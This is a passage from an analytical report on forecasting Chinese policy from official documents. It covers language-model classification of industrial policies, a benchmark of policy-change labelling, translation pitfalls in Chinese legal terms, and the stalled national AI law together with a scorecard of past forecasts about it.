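The main model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, read each document in full. It answered eleven questions before judging whether the document was an industrial policy, then quoted the relevant passages, explained its reasoning and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The researchers could check whether the quoted words appeared in the document. A stronger model then used the titles of the likely candidates to score how clearly each was *not* an industrial policy. A document counted as an industrial policy if the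 first score was above 60, the second was below 60 and they differed by more than 15. That left 768,387 documents, from which further rounds extracted the industries, tone and policy tools.

Compared with using only the first model's scores and a cutoff of 90, the final method, with its extra rounds, removed 317,714 documents and added 179,703. Further review also cut the average number of policy tools per document from 6.37 to 4.42. Some of the discarded tools never appeared in the document, though governments commonly use them for the purpose in question.

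For their final, less demanding checks, Fang and colleagues looked at random samples, examined which words were common in each category, and compared the results with the history of electric vehicle policy. None of these checks gives an error rate comparable to the agreement scores Sun and colleagues reported for their classifier. Fang and colleagues' comparison with keyword searches isn't independent, because they chose the keywords using the language models' labels.

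Their evidence on centralisation is still fairly strong. Until 2012, city and provincial documents cited central policies less and less often. After 2013 they cited them more, although the trend reversed slightly after 2018. Before 2013, the central government's choice of target industries did little to predict a city's, after accounting for its province's choices. After 2013 the link became clearly positive. A revised version by Fang and colleagues, covering 3.3 million documents, still places the turning point in 2013. But the two studies took most of their documents from the same legal database, so a gap in it could affect both.

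### Does central text predict what happens next?

The electric vehicle check is also a small test of timing. China introduced national support programmes in 2009 and 2013, and the share of industrial policies about electric vehicles rose sharply after each. An analyst waiting for that share to rise would have missed the 2009 decision. But the government based its 2013 programme partly on local pilots, so documents published after the 2009 decision could have given early signs of the 2013 one.

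Fang and colleagues tested timing more generally. For each city, year and detailed industry, they recorded whether at least one city document targeted the industry. They compared this with whether the province and the central government targeted it in each year from six years before to six years after. City targeting matched provincial and central targeting most strongly in the same year, and only weakly in nearby years. Cities followed their provinces more closely than they followed Beijing.

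So central text predicts provincial and city text, but usually with a lag of less than a year. The energy plan that followed the "AI+" opinions within two weeks fits this pattern, as do the provincial plans that followed the national plan of 2017. But a same-year match doesn't prove that the central text came first, and it doesn't help a forecaster who has only last year's documents.

Someone forecasting a city's policy could learn more from the city's own history than from central documents. Fang and colleagues estimated that a city was roughly 45 percent more likely to target an industry if it had done so the year before. Any text-based method has to beat a forecast based on such past choices. New mayors and party secretaries also tended to favour industries they had supported in their previous cities, so news of an appointment may sometimes be more useful than another central document.

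The link with subsidies is more useful to forecasters because it connects policy text to government spending. Fang and colleagues matched the documents to tax records for more than a million companies from 2008 to 2020. Companies in industries with supportive policies received about 6 percent more in subsidies on average, but the increase was only 1.8 percent among companies that already existed. Subsidies tended to be higher in the two years after a supportive document, which suggests that the text came before the money.

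Restrictive documents had the opposite timing, with subsidies high before the government issued them and flat or lower afterwards. Fang and colleagues think officials were trying to control industries that earlier support had overheated. High subsidies may therefore be an earlier sign of a coming crackdown than official language.

The results for new companies are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that changes in text come first. The rate at which companies entered an industry rose a year before a supportive policy. Companies may have heard that the policy was coming, or officials may have chosen industries that were already growing, since cities tend to target industries in which they are already strong. After a restrictive policy, the entry rate took about two years to fall.

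Fang and colleagues call their findings descriptive, because governments don't choose industries at random. A forecaster can still use a correlation without knowing its cause, as long as it lasts. But documents from cities that imitate others, such as a late announcement of an AI cluster, may deserve less weight. Fang and colleagues found that cities that were late to target an industry were less likely to set specific targets and provided less funding. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China’s Industrial Policies*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, adds that these cities attracted smaller and less productive companies.

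### Has anyone tested forecasts of AI policy?

No published study seems to have fixed a text-based method in advance and then tested its AI policy forecasts against later events. Fang and colleagues' documents end in 2022, before the generative AI rules, and Luo and colleagues identified policies only up to 2020, so neither study covers "AI+". Chang and colleagues applied their method to Chinese AI policy from 1980 to 2024 and tested it on pairs of directives that were new to the model. But that test measures whether a model can label a change between two existing documents, not whether it can predict the next one.

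Part of the difficulty is that a method fixed at the end of 2022 would have only a handful of major national AI decisions to predict by the end of 2026, so a few lucky guesses could make it look good. Researchers could get a much larger sample by predicting which local policies in any field will become national. Luo and colleagues' data would allow that if someone rebuilt the list of names using only what was available at each date. The hardest year in such a test would be 2013, because a model trained on the previous decade would have predicted that local governments would keep ignoring most of what Beijing told them.

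## Can machines and translators tell what a document changes?

A forecaster who finds a new directive early still has to work out what it changes, and most directives change very little. In November 2026 Chang and colleagues published a test of whether software can do this, in which experts and language models read an earlier Chinese directive and a later one, then said what the later one did to existing policy. The experts often disagreed with each other, and the leading commercial models did worse. Anyone working in English also depends on a translation, which can hide a change or introduce one that isn't in the Chinese.

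### A thousand pairs of directives

The benchmark has 1,000 pairs of policy paragraphs, and the paragraphs in each pair come from different documents. For each pair, an expert first decided whether both paragraphs belonged to the same programme or set of rules. If they did, the expert judged whether the later paragraph continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed the earlier one.

| Label | Pairs | Example |
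|---|---|---|
| Continues | 255 | Xuzhou issued a notice on work-injury insurance in 2012 and the same notice for 2016 |
| Broadens | 171 | The water ministry issued opinions on managing village water supply in 2003, then set staffing standards in 2004 |
| Narrows | 176 | Guangdong applied special electricity prices to steelmakers in 2007, then exempted some companies in 2011 |
| Reverses | 127 | Lüliang promoted stock market listings in 2020, then repealed the document in 2025 |
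| Different policy | 271 | Jilin City regulated its piped gas in 1993, and Benxi regulated its own gas in 2013 |

Chang and colleagues use the label "broadens" for wider coverage and more resources, but also for new obligations and stricter requirements, so a policy that "broadens" has not necessarily become more lenient. The label would apply if China doubled subsidies for chatbot companies, and also if it made them pass an extra security check. "Narrows" includes relaxed obligations, which is why Guangdong's exemption for steelmakers counts as narrowing.

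Real changes are so rare that the researchers had to search for them. In their first sample of 300 pairs, only 35 broadened a policy, six narrowed one, and none reversed one. The finished benchmark can therefore test whether someone recognises a change, but it can't show how common changes are.

### How much agreement is luck?

Two people who call most pairs unrelated will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

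kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two experts each sort 100 pairs, and each calls 80 of them unrelated and 20 related. They agree on 70 of the unrelated pairs and 10 of the related ones, so their observed agreement is 0.80. If they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, their expected agreement would have been 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), which is 0.375. A kappa of 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance.

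In the real test, two experts independently labelled 119 pairs and chose the same one of the five labels 75.6 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.527. They agreed more on the simpler question of whether the two directives concerned the same policy, with a kappa of 0.730. They agreed much less on whether the later directive continued, broadened or narrowed the earlier one, which is the question a forecaster cares about. In the 20 cases where both experts thought it did one of the three, they agreed on which in only seven, about as many as if they had picked at random.

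The models labelled all 1,000 pairs, and Chang and colleagues compared their answers with the benchmark's labels:

| Labeller | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two experts, compared with each other | 0.527 |
| Qwen3-14B, after training on labelled pairs | 0.524 |
| Qwen3-32B, with instructions only | 0.337 |
| DeepSeek-V3, with instructions only | 0.282 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with instructions only | 0.273 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with instructions only | 0.265 |
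| GPT-5, with instructions only | 0.256 |

The four commercial models date from 2025 or slightly earlier, so these scores probably understate what a forecaster could get from a model at the end of 2026. The instructions also affected the scores slightly. In one version of the test, the researchers mistakenly told the models that about 90 percent of pairs were related, when the true figure was 73 percent, and the models called at least 95 percent of the pairs related. With the figure corrected, GPT-5 reached 0.307.

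Training helped far more. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.202 without training. After training on 50 labelled pairs it scored 0.315, already better than the four commercial models in the main test. It kept improving with more pairs, up to the roughly 800 available for each round of training. A few days of labelling by an expert may therefore help more than access to a larger model.

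The two scores at the top of the table measure different things, although Chang and colleagues say that the trained model reached the human ceiling. The model was scored on how well it matched labels from people who had been told to call two directives unrelated only if their subjects clearly differed. The two experts who scored 0.527 followed a stricter rule, under which directives had to belong to the same programme to count as related.

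The choice of rule makes a large difference. When one expert relabelled some of the harder pairs under the stricter rule, the trained model's kappa on 117 of them was 0.113, while GPT-5's was 0.255. One person's labels for a small, difficult sample aren't conclusive, but the model seems to have partly learned one team's idea of what counts as the same policy. A forecaster who defines a policy differently would have to retrain the model.

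### Why reversals are easiest and narrowing is hardest

The trained model was best at identifying reversals, with an F1 score of 0.780, and worst at identifying narrowings, at 0.544. The four commercial models had a similar gap, scoring between 0.47 and 0.62 on reversals and between 0.12 and 0.36 on narrowings.

When a Chinese government body repeals a document, it usually includes a standard word such as *feizhi* ("repeal") and cites the old document's number. In 99 percent of the reversal pairs, the repeal wording appeared in the first 1,500 characters, which was all the text the models were given in the main test. Narrowings rarely have such a marker. To identify one, the reader has to compare who each directive covers and what it requires of them, and officials sometimes describe a restriction as an "optimisation".

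Reversals also look easy because of how the researchers found them. They searched for documents that combined repeal wording with another document's number, and sampled from the 78,247 candidates. Reversals that didn't use the usual wording were unlikely to appear in the benchmark.

The end of China's Zero-COVID policy was that kind of reversal. In January 2020 the National Health Commission put COVID-19 under the control measures for the most dangerous class of infectious diseases. On December 7, 2022 the central government's COVID task force abandoned most of the strict controls in a "Notice on Further Optimizing and Implementing COVID-19 Prevention and Control Measures". The title suggests a minor improvement. Chang and colleagues point out that the government justified the change by appealing to economic growth and social stability, so the vocabulary changed along with the policy. Software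 that matched documents by similar wording could have classified the two as being about different things.

A person who read the notice could see that the policy had changed, because its ten measures let people with mild cases isolate at home. A good model might detect this too, but the evidence isn't encouraging. On the 19 pairs with the least similar wording, the trained model got more than half of the related ones wrong, mostly by labelling them as different policies. That is a tiny sample, but forecasters most need help finding changes like these.

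Forecasters also can't rely on how forceful a document sounds. Chang and colleagues placed wording on a scale from prohibitions to vague aspirations and tested whether a shift towards stronger or weaker wording showed the direction of a policy change. Used alone, the measure was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.02, partly because only about a fifth of the pairs had enough usable text in both documents. Adding it to the trained model didn't help. An analyst who sees "should" change to "must" still has to find out who the requirement applies to and what it requires.

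### What the classifier found in China's AI policy

Chang and colleagues then ran their trained classifier on about 66,000 pairs of AI-related documents. The study covers 1980 to 2024, but it has no pairs from before 1993, and almost 99 percent come from Xi's years in power.

| Period | Continues | Broadens | Narrows | Reverses | Different policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–2002 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
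| 2003–2012 (Hu) | 128 | 36 | 10 | 0 | 542 |
| 2013–2024 (Xi) | 3,109 | 1,147 | 86 | 18 | 60,951 |

The researchers conclude that China's AI policy hasn't been the steady tightening that Western media often describe. That may be true, but the 1,147 expansions are poor evidence for it, because a stricter rule also counts as an expansion. Some of those pairs probably involve new subsidies and others new controls. The counts can't help predict whether China will promote or restrict AI until someone separates the two.

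The figures give a rough base rate. Among the Xi-era pairs that concerned the same policy, 71 percent continued it, 26 percent broadened it and 2 percent narrowed it. A forecaster who expects a follow-up to an existing AI directive, and knows nothing else about it, should therefore predict that it will continue the policy. If the follow-up does change the policy, it will most likely broaden it.

These percentages could be well off, because the classifier had to find a few changes among some 61,000 unrelated pairs. If it mislabelled just 1 percent of those pairs as expansions, it would have produced about 610 false expansions, more than half of the reported total. On the benchmark, it mislabelled 41 percent of the unrelated pairs, though many of them were deliberately difficult. The researchers planned to check only ten AI pairs manually.

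The difference between levels of government is easier to believe. The classifier found a change in 9.7 percent of national pairs and 7.6 percent of ministerial ones, but only 1.6 percent of provincial ones. That fits the evidence that provinces mostly repeat central policy, so a forecaster with limited time should read Beijing's documents first.

The provincial ranking is less useful because it is based on changes as a share of all pairs, including unrelated ones. Anhui had the highest share, at 15.5 percent of 477 pairs, and Jilin had the lowest, at 0.5 percent of 17,112. Jilin's share may be low only because the database holds far more routine paperwork from that province.

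### Turning labels into forecasts

The classifier can label a change only once the government has published both documents, while a forecaster has only the first.

The labels could still help, because they provide a long list of dated policy changes, which tests of forecasting methods usually lack. With a reliable list, researchers could check whether speeches or newspaper articles changed before the directives did. They could also record how often provinces narrow a central policy when they reissue it, and use that rate to forecast what provinces will do with the next one.

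Such a list would need accurate dates. In a separate test on 20,000 pairs from government websites, mostly from 2024 or later, Chang and colleagues read ten changes that the classifier had labelled with high confidence. Eight of the labels were clearly right. In one of the other two cases, a website had reposted a repealed document with a new date, so the classifier compared the two documents in the wrong order. The same mistake in a study of timing could make a policy seem to come before the text that announced it.

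Drafts offer the best chance of advance notice. If a regulator publishes a draft for comment, a model can compare it with the rules in force and describe the proposed change before it takes effect. But the regulator may soften the draft, as happened with the generative AI rules of 2023, so the forecaster also needs a record of how past drafts changed before they became final.

### Three Chinese terms that mislead in English

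The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm, so a translator has to choose how to render it. According to the notes to CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), its translation of the "AI+" opinions, the translator used "safety", "security" or both at their discretion. In the translation, the State Council wants AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and it also wants better "security assessment" of AI and a new pattern of "safety and security governance".

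English-speaking readers tend to connect "AI safety" with accidents and loss of control, and "AI security" with hackers, spies and the stability of the state. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either, so an analyst who counts "AI safety" in translated documents is partly counting translators' preferences. The MERICS observation that "security" appears in Chinese documents that mention AI has the same problem if the original word was *anquan*. Context often settles the meaning. For instance, when the Cyberspace Administration requires an *anquan* assessment of a chatbot, much of the concern is about political content. A forecast that China will "require AI safety testing" could therefore come true in a way its author didn't intend.

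The title of the "AI+" document misleads in a different way. It translates *yijian* as "opinions", which in English are views that other people can ignore. The State Council numbered these opinions as an official document and addressed them to every provincial government and ministry. China's official English-language media usually call such texts "guidelines", which still sounds optional. The energy authorities published their own plan within two weeks, which neither translation would lead a reader to expect.

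Many sentences in the opinions are weaker than orders. They tell officials to "encourage", "support" or "explore" something, and let them decide how and how much. A document's title alone is also a poor guide to what the document does. Guangdong exempted its steelmakers in a "reply", and the central government dismantled Zero-COVID in a "notice".

Chinese law has two ways to change a statute. An amendment (*xiuzheng*) changes particular provisions, while a revision (*xiuding*) reworks the law and reissues the whole text. The word *xiugai* covers both, so people who follow legislation can't tell from the word alone which kind of change is coming. NPC Observer usually translates it as "modification", but uses the more exact word when other evidence, such as a published draft, shows which kind it is.

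In Category I of the legislature's current five-year plan, 46 laws have the same Chinese label, *xiugai*. NPC Observer translates it as "revision" for 31 of them, "amendment" for three and "modification" for 12. These distinctions help readers, but they add information that the Chinese lacks. A program that read only the English might conclude that the legislature had already decided to overhaul the Company Law but hadn't decided how to change the Cybersecurity Law. The legislature may well have made those decisions, but the Chinese plan doesn't show them.

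The plan also tells the legislature to start work to "clean up" (*qingli*) national laws, a phrase that is easy to skip because it sounds like housekeeping. NPC Observer explains that it means a comprehensive review to find outdated provisions and conflicts between laws. Chang and colleagues warn that officials can hide a policy reversal in a routine list of documents they are cleaning up.

### Comparing official English with the Chinese

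Official English versions can make one phrase look like two. The word *zhineng* means both "smart" and "intelligent", so the "new pattern of smart economy" in CSET's translation of the "AI+" opinions looks different from the "new form of the intelligent economy" in People's Daily Online's article on the 2026 work report. In Chinese, the opinions and the work report both use *zhineng jingji* ("smart" or "intelligent economy") and *xin xingtai* ("new form" or "new pattern"). An analyst who searched English texts for People's Daily Online's wording would have missed the phrase in the opinions and dated it more than six months too late.

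CSET's translation can also make it look as if a single document changes its terms. The Chinese text uses the same term in its 2027 and 2030 targets for smart devices and AI agents, but the translation has "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030. A careful reader might wonder whether the government planned to measure something different in 2030. Translators often vary their words to make a text read better, but a change of wording in an official document can be meaningful, so this variation can mislead readers.

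Governments may also change the tone of their own statements when they translate them. *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (2025) compared Russian transcripts of political summits with the Kremlin's official English translations by counting positive, negative and subjective words, and found that the two versions differed in sentiment. Languages differ in how often they use emotional words, so this doesn't prove that the Kremlin was trying to mislead foreigners. Either way, a change in the sentiment of official English translations is weak evidence of a change in policy.

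Many documents have no official English translation to check. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a database of 1,233 laws, rules and other AI policy documents from around the world, 23 of which have Chinese source text. Of those 23, two have a published translation, 11 have a machine translation whose quality nobody has formally checked, and ten have no English text. The database also counts Chinese policies as English if the text came from an English publication, so users may not realise how much of the database depends on translation.

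### Does machine translation work for text analysis?

The best-known test is *No Longer Lost in Translation* (de Vries, Schoonvelde and Schumacher, 2018), which compared Google Translate's English versions of European Parliament debates with those of the parliament's professional translators. The debates were from 2007 to 2011, in Danish, French, German, Polish and Spanish. Word counts were highly similar, and topic models found much the same topics in the same debates. The researchers used Google's 2016 software, from before it switched to neural networks, so today's translations should be better.

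But we can learn little from the test about Chinese, or about obligations. Before counting words, de Vries and colleagues removed all numbers and the most common words, as researchers usually do for topic models. Lists of common words typically include "not". Their method could therefore give a perfect score to a translation that turned a ban into a permission and a target of 70 percent into one of 17.

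Later studies covered more languages. In *Automated content analysis across six languages* (2019), Windsor, Cupit and Windsor counted categories of words in human and machine translations of United Nations documents and concluded that researchers could use machine translation for sources in other languages. In *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis* (2023), Chew, Weisman and colleagues tested 16 languages, including Chinese, and found that measures of sentiment and topic had "adequate-to-excellent accuracy" after translation into English.

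Chew and colleagues worked with tweets, which have little in common with State Council documents. They also tested the translations by having software translate each tweet into English and back, then comparing the result with the original. This check can miss the errors that matter most here. If a program translates *anquan* as "security" where officials meant "safety", it will probably translate "security" back into *anquan*, and the comparison won't show the error.

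*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) came closer to forecasting, because it tested whether GPT-4o could use speeches from the European Parliament to predict whether each speaker voted for or against the proposal. Half of the votes in the test were against, so guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time. GPT-4o was right 84.2 percent of the time with speeches in their original languages. When the researchers translated the speeches first, its accuracy fell to 78.1 percent with GPT-4o's own translations, 76.4 percent with Google's and 75.8 percent with those of an older model, T5.

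Even with the best translations, GPT-4o made over a third more errors than with the original speeches. It could already read the original languages, so translating the speeches only removed information. Newer models may lose less, but a forecaster whose model reads Chinese has little reason to give it English translations.

The study also found errors unrelated to translation. One speaker complained that a policy had been implemented slowly and disappointingly, but still wanted to go ahead. GPT-4o predicted that the speaker would vote against. Chinese leaders often criticise how officials have carried out a policy they intend to keep, so a model that reacts to tone could make the same mistake with their speeches.

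Machine translation seems to handle indirect language worst. *PolERo* (2026) tested whether models could recognise the different ways politicians avoid questions in Romanian. When the researchers added machine-translated training examples, results worsened most for deflecting and dodging, the categories with the lowest translation quality. Official Chinese also conveys much of its meaning indirectly, though it differs from the language of an evasive interview.

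### Does "not" survive translation?

Current models rarely lose a negation in translation, which is the most obvious way for a translation to reverse a policy. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tested six open models on English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, and found they preserved negation almost perfectly. Sometimes the models dropped the word "not" but kept the meaning, for example by translating the Chinese for "not willing" as "unwilling". Many of the test sentences had only one clause, though, while a sentence in a Chinese directive can have a dozen.

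Models have more trouble using a negative than translating it. Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026). Depending on the model, 37 to 71 percent of the answers were the same as for the question without "not" (in this example, "Madrid"). So if a forecaster asks a model which companies a rule does *not* cover, the answer may be wrong even if the translation is perfect. It is safer to ask for all the companies the rule covers, with the relevant sentences, and work out the rest.

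Phrases with a special meaning are harder to translate. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) checked 900 translations from nine systems. The best system, GPT-4, made errors in 28 percent of cases, and the usual automatic measures of translation quality were poor at detecting them. GPT-4 is now an old model, and set phrases in policy documents aren't quite idioms, but like idioms they can mean something that a reader wouldn't guess from the words. For example, the "AI+" opinions mention "good houses", and CSET added a footnote to explain that these are safe, comfortable and environmentally friendly homes with smart appliances.

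Literal translation is often a mistake with idioms, but it can be the best choice for set formulas, as long as the translator uses the same English every time and explains it once. An analyst can look up what a formula means, but can't tell that officials have changed it if its English translation already varies between documents.

### Errors that average out and errors that flip a forecast

Whether a translation error matters depends on what the forecaster does with the text. Suppose translation software fails to recognise "artificial intelligence" in 5 percent of the documents that mention it. If the true share of documents mentioning AI is 9 percent, the forecaster will measure 8.55 percent. If the software misses 5 percent every year, all the figures will be slightly too low, but the trend will be right. That is why machine translation works well for counts and topics across thousands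 of documents.

But the errors have to stay the same over time. Suppose 100 documents a year contain *anquan*, and a translation service uses "safety" in 70 of them. After an update, it uses "safety" in only 40. An analyst would see mentions of safety fall by 43 percent and might conclude that China had lost interest in the subject, even though the use of *anquan* hadn't changed. Collecting more documents wouldn't help, because the same error would affect all of them. The analyst could avoid the problem by retranslating the whole collection with one version of the software, or by counting *anquan* in the originals.

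Translation errors can also differ between groups of authors. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) compared translations of European Parliament speeches in 21 languages and found that translation quality varied with the speaker's party. Nobody seems to have run the same test on documents from Chinese institutions. If software translates the State Council's polished prose better than a county government's notices, for example, the difference in quality could look like a difference in policy.

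A forecast about one rule is vulnerable to translation errors because it may depend on a single word. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) tested whether language models can detect serious errors, including a reversed negative, a change in the strength of a word like "must" or "may", and a wrong number, date or name. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a typical case in a Danish translation of a law exam, where a plot of 200 acres became 200 hectares, about two and a half times as large. An error like that would hardly affect a count of words about land, but it could change the answer to the legal question.

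The strength of an obligation can be particularly easy to mistranslate from Chinese. Chinese laws commonly use *yingdang* for a binding duty, but translators may render it as "shall", "should" or "must". A forecaster who reads "companies should register their models" in a translated draft might give mandatory registration a 30 percent chance, but might give it 90 percent if the same Chinese sentence were translated as "companies must register their models".

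Checking for such errors doesn't take long, because a forecast usually depends on only a few sentences in a document. Someone who reads Chinese can compare the translation of those sentences with the original and confirm who has to do what, and by when. For a forecast about the "AI+" targets, checking two sentences would be enough to discover that the "penetration rate" for 2027 and the "adoption rate" for 2030 are the same measure.

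## Whether announced plans become law, as China's AI law shows

China's State Council put a national AI law on its legislative agenda in June 2023, and some newspapers and lawyers predicted a draft within months. By early December 2026, the State Council hadn't submitted one to the legislature. The case is a useful test of whether announced plans become law because the official mentions have dates and exact wording, and several forecasters recorded their predictions.

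### "Preparing to submit" a draft

The State Council's annual agenda divides bills into two groups with similar names. The 2023 agenda, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, lists 17 bills under *ni tiqing*, meaning that the State Council plans to submit them to the NPC Standing Committee, the smaller body that passes most Chinese laws. It names a ministry or agency to draft each of them. Another 34 bills, including the AI law, come under *yubei tiqing*, "preparing to submit", with no drafter named.

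China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates the lists that the State Council published in May 2026. None of the 17 bills from the first group was still waiting on those lists, but 16 of the 34 from the second group were. Another 17 of the 34 were no longer listed, it seems mostly because the State Council had submitted them. The last was the AI law, which was also no longer listed, though the legislature had never received a draft. So at most half of the bills that the State Council was "preparing to submit" in 2023 reached the legislature in almost three years.

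Even bills marked *ni tiqing* may not reach the legislature that year. The State Council's *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025) lists 16 such bills, and five of them reappeared on the equivalent list in 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026), a law firm's review, counts only four because it omits the revision of the law on bidding for public contracts. A forecaster could therefore expect about two thirds of these bills to reach the legislature within a year.

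### A topic without a title

The legislature's own five-year plan, published on September 7, 2023, has three categories. Category I bills are fairly ready, and the State Council or another body plans to submit them before the term ends in March 2028. Category II bills need more work, and their drafters will submit them when conditions are ripe. Category III covers subjects that still need research.

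AI moved up from Category III in the previous plan to Category I, but it isn't one of the 79 numbered projects there. It appears in a closing paragraph, translated by NPC Observer, under which the legislature will schedule work "at the appropriate time" if advancing "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" requires it to pass, change, repeal or interpret laws, or to make a decision. The same sentence covers national defence, regional development and several other broad subjects.

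NPC Observer warned at the time that this gave AI legislation the same priority as other Category I projects but did not guarantee that the legislature would consider an AI law. The previous plan gave some reason for optimism, because it had a similar paragraph and the legislature went on to pass a fair number of bills on defence and national security. But the paragraph doesn't require a separate AI law, so an amendment with a few sentences on AI would be enough.

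A bill can also pass without being in the plan. The 2023 plan dropped a proposed law on activities in Antarctica, and NPC Observer guessed it might become part of an environmental code. The legislature passed it as a separate law on November 6, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The AI law's absence from the numbered list is a bad sign, but an AI law could still pass.

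### An amendment instead of a law

The State Council released its next agenda on May 9, 2024, according to China IP Law Update's *China’s State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan* (2024). The AI law was again in the "preparing to submit" group, so it had made no visible progress in a year.

That July, Wang Hongyu, who directed the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, explained the legislature's thinking on AI at a conference in Beijing, according to a summary by Geopolitechs (2024). Wang wanted officials to start by applying existing law to AI, with new interpretations where necessary. For particular uses, such as connected cars, local governments or the State Council could write the rules. Where the industry had an urgent problem, the legislature could pass a "small, fast, and nimble" law or amend an old one. Wang also warned that too much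 concern for safety could hold back the technology and cause China to lose its competitive position.

The speech suggested that officials were in no hurry to write a comprehensive AI law, even though the agenda listed the law for a second year. Someone who read only the agenda might have thought the law was getting closer.

The State Council's May 2025 agenda no longer listed the law by name in either group, even among the bills still being prepared. Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) says the law "did not advance on the priority ladder", which understates the change. The legislature promised in its March 2025 work report only to intensify research on legislation in AI and other emerging sectors, according to China Daily.

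In October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, the kind of narrow change Wang had described. According to the state broadcaster, CCTV (2025), the amendment adds one article of general principles on AI, which supports research and infrastructure and calls for better ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. A spokesperson for the Legislative Affairs Commission called the amendment's approach to legal liability a "small incision".

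This makes it harder to say whether China followed through. The closing paragraph of the five-year plan allows for modifying existing laws, and the legislature modified one to promote the healthy development of AI. By that standard, China had already done what it planned, but a forecast of a separate AI law would not yet have come true.

### The wording gets stronger in 2026

In the official texts of March 2026, China promised only research on AI legislation. China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026) reported that the Standing Committee would "strengthen research" on AI legislation, while it planned to "make" or "advance" laws on several other subjects. Xinhua's *Minister* (2026) reported that the justice minister, He Rong, promised on March 12 to accelerate this research. The minister's promise matters more than most because the justice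 ministry coordinates the drafting of laws.

The State Council and the legislature both published their 2026 agendas on May 11. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quoted both, and the wording differs:

| Agenda | Chinese wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| State Council | 加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法 | Accelerate comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI |
| Legislature | 抓紧开展调研和起草工作，视情安排审议 | Promptly carry out research and drafting, and schedule review as circumstances allow |

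The State Council's wording is stronger than the legislature's, which leaves the timing open. But the State Council's wording comes from the introduction to its agenda, and the lists that follow, of 14 bills to be submitted and 28 it is preparing to submit, don't include an AI law. The official English summary in China Daily's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) didn't mention AI, so someone who relied on it would have missed the change.

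The planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, went further on July 31, when its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up work on the *rengong zhineng fa*, or "AI Law", according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). Neither of the May agendas had used the title "AI Law". On November 3 another official at the agency, Wang Ruomeng, promised to accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the statement and noted that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

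Three days later the Standing Committee closed its latest session. It passed the Antarctic law and laws on cross-border corruption and public-interest lawsuits by prosecutors. It also ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which isn't a law regulating AI in China. The bills reported from the August session didn't include an AI law either, although Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) noted that a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law had a chapter on autonomous vehicles. Some binding AI rules may therefore appear in laws on other subjects.

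### How the forecasts did

Several English-language reports in June 2023 treated "preparing to submit" as a promise. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) said the legislature would receive a draft that year. TechNode (2023) said that the State Council would submit a draft but that there was no specific timeline. *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023* (Feng, 2023) listed a draft AI law among more than 50 measures up for review. The two groups of bills add up to 51, so the article probably combined them.

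Accurate descriptions were available in English at the time. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) reported that the agenda included "preparing a draft". In August, *Forum* (2023), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, said even more cautiously that the State Council would "work toward drafting" a law. Neither phrase specifies when to expect a draft.

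The law firm Akin's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (March 2024) called the timeline for a Chinese AI law uncertain. Within a month, its *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (dated April 16, 2024) stated that the State Council would submit a draft that year under the 2024 plan. The State Council didn't issue that plan until May 9, so either the article's date is wrong or Akin was describing a different document.

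| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Times | June 2023 | Draft submitted in 2023 | Wrong |
| TechNode | June 2023 | Draft submitted, no date | Can't be scored without a deadline |
| Feng | June 2023 | Legislature expected to review a draft | Can't be scored without a deadline |
| NPC Observer | September 2023 | Review by 2028 possible but not certain | Reasonable so far, but consistent with either outcome |
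| Akin | March 2024 | Timeline uncertain | Reasonable, but too vague to score |
| Akin | April 2024 | Draft submitted in 2024 | Wrong |
| Geopolitechs | July 2024 | No law for at least two to three years | Right for two years, with the third ending in July 2027 |

Both forecasts that gave a year for the draft were wrong. The best forecast came from Geopolitechs, which set a loose deadline and relied on what a legislative official had said about the law. Still, it predicted that nothing would happen soon. Someone who knew nothing about China could have predicted "no AI law this year" every year and been right so far, though they would be wrong in the year the law passed.

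Scholars' drafts can also cause confusion, because they may influence an official text but don't show that the State Council has one. Seven law schools produced the proposal that Akin described in March 2024, another group published a model law that April, and scholars at Zhejiang University released their own in October 2026.

### Why listed laws take so long

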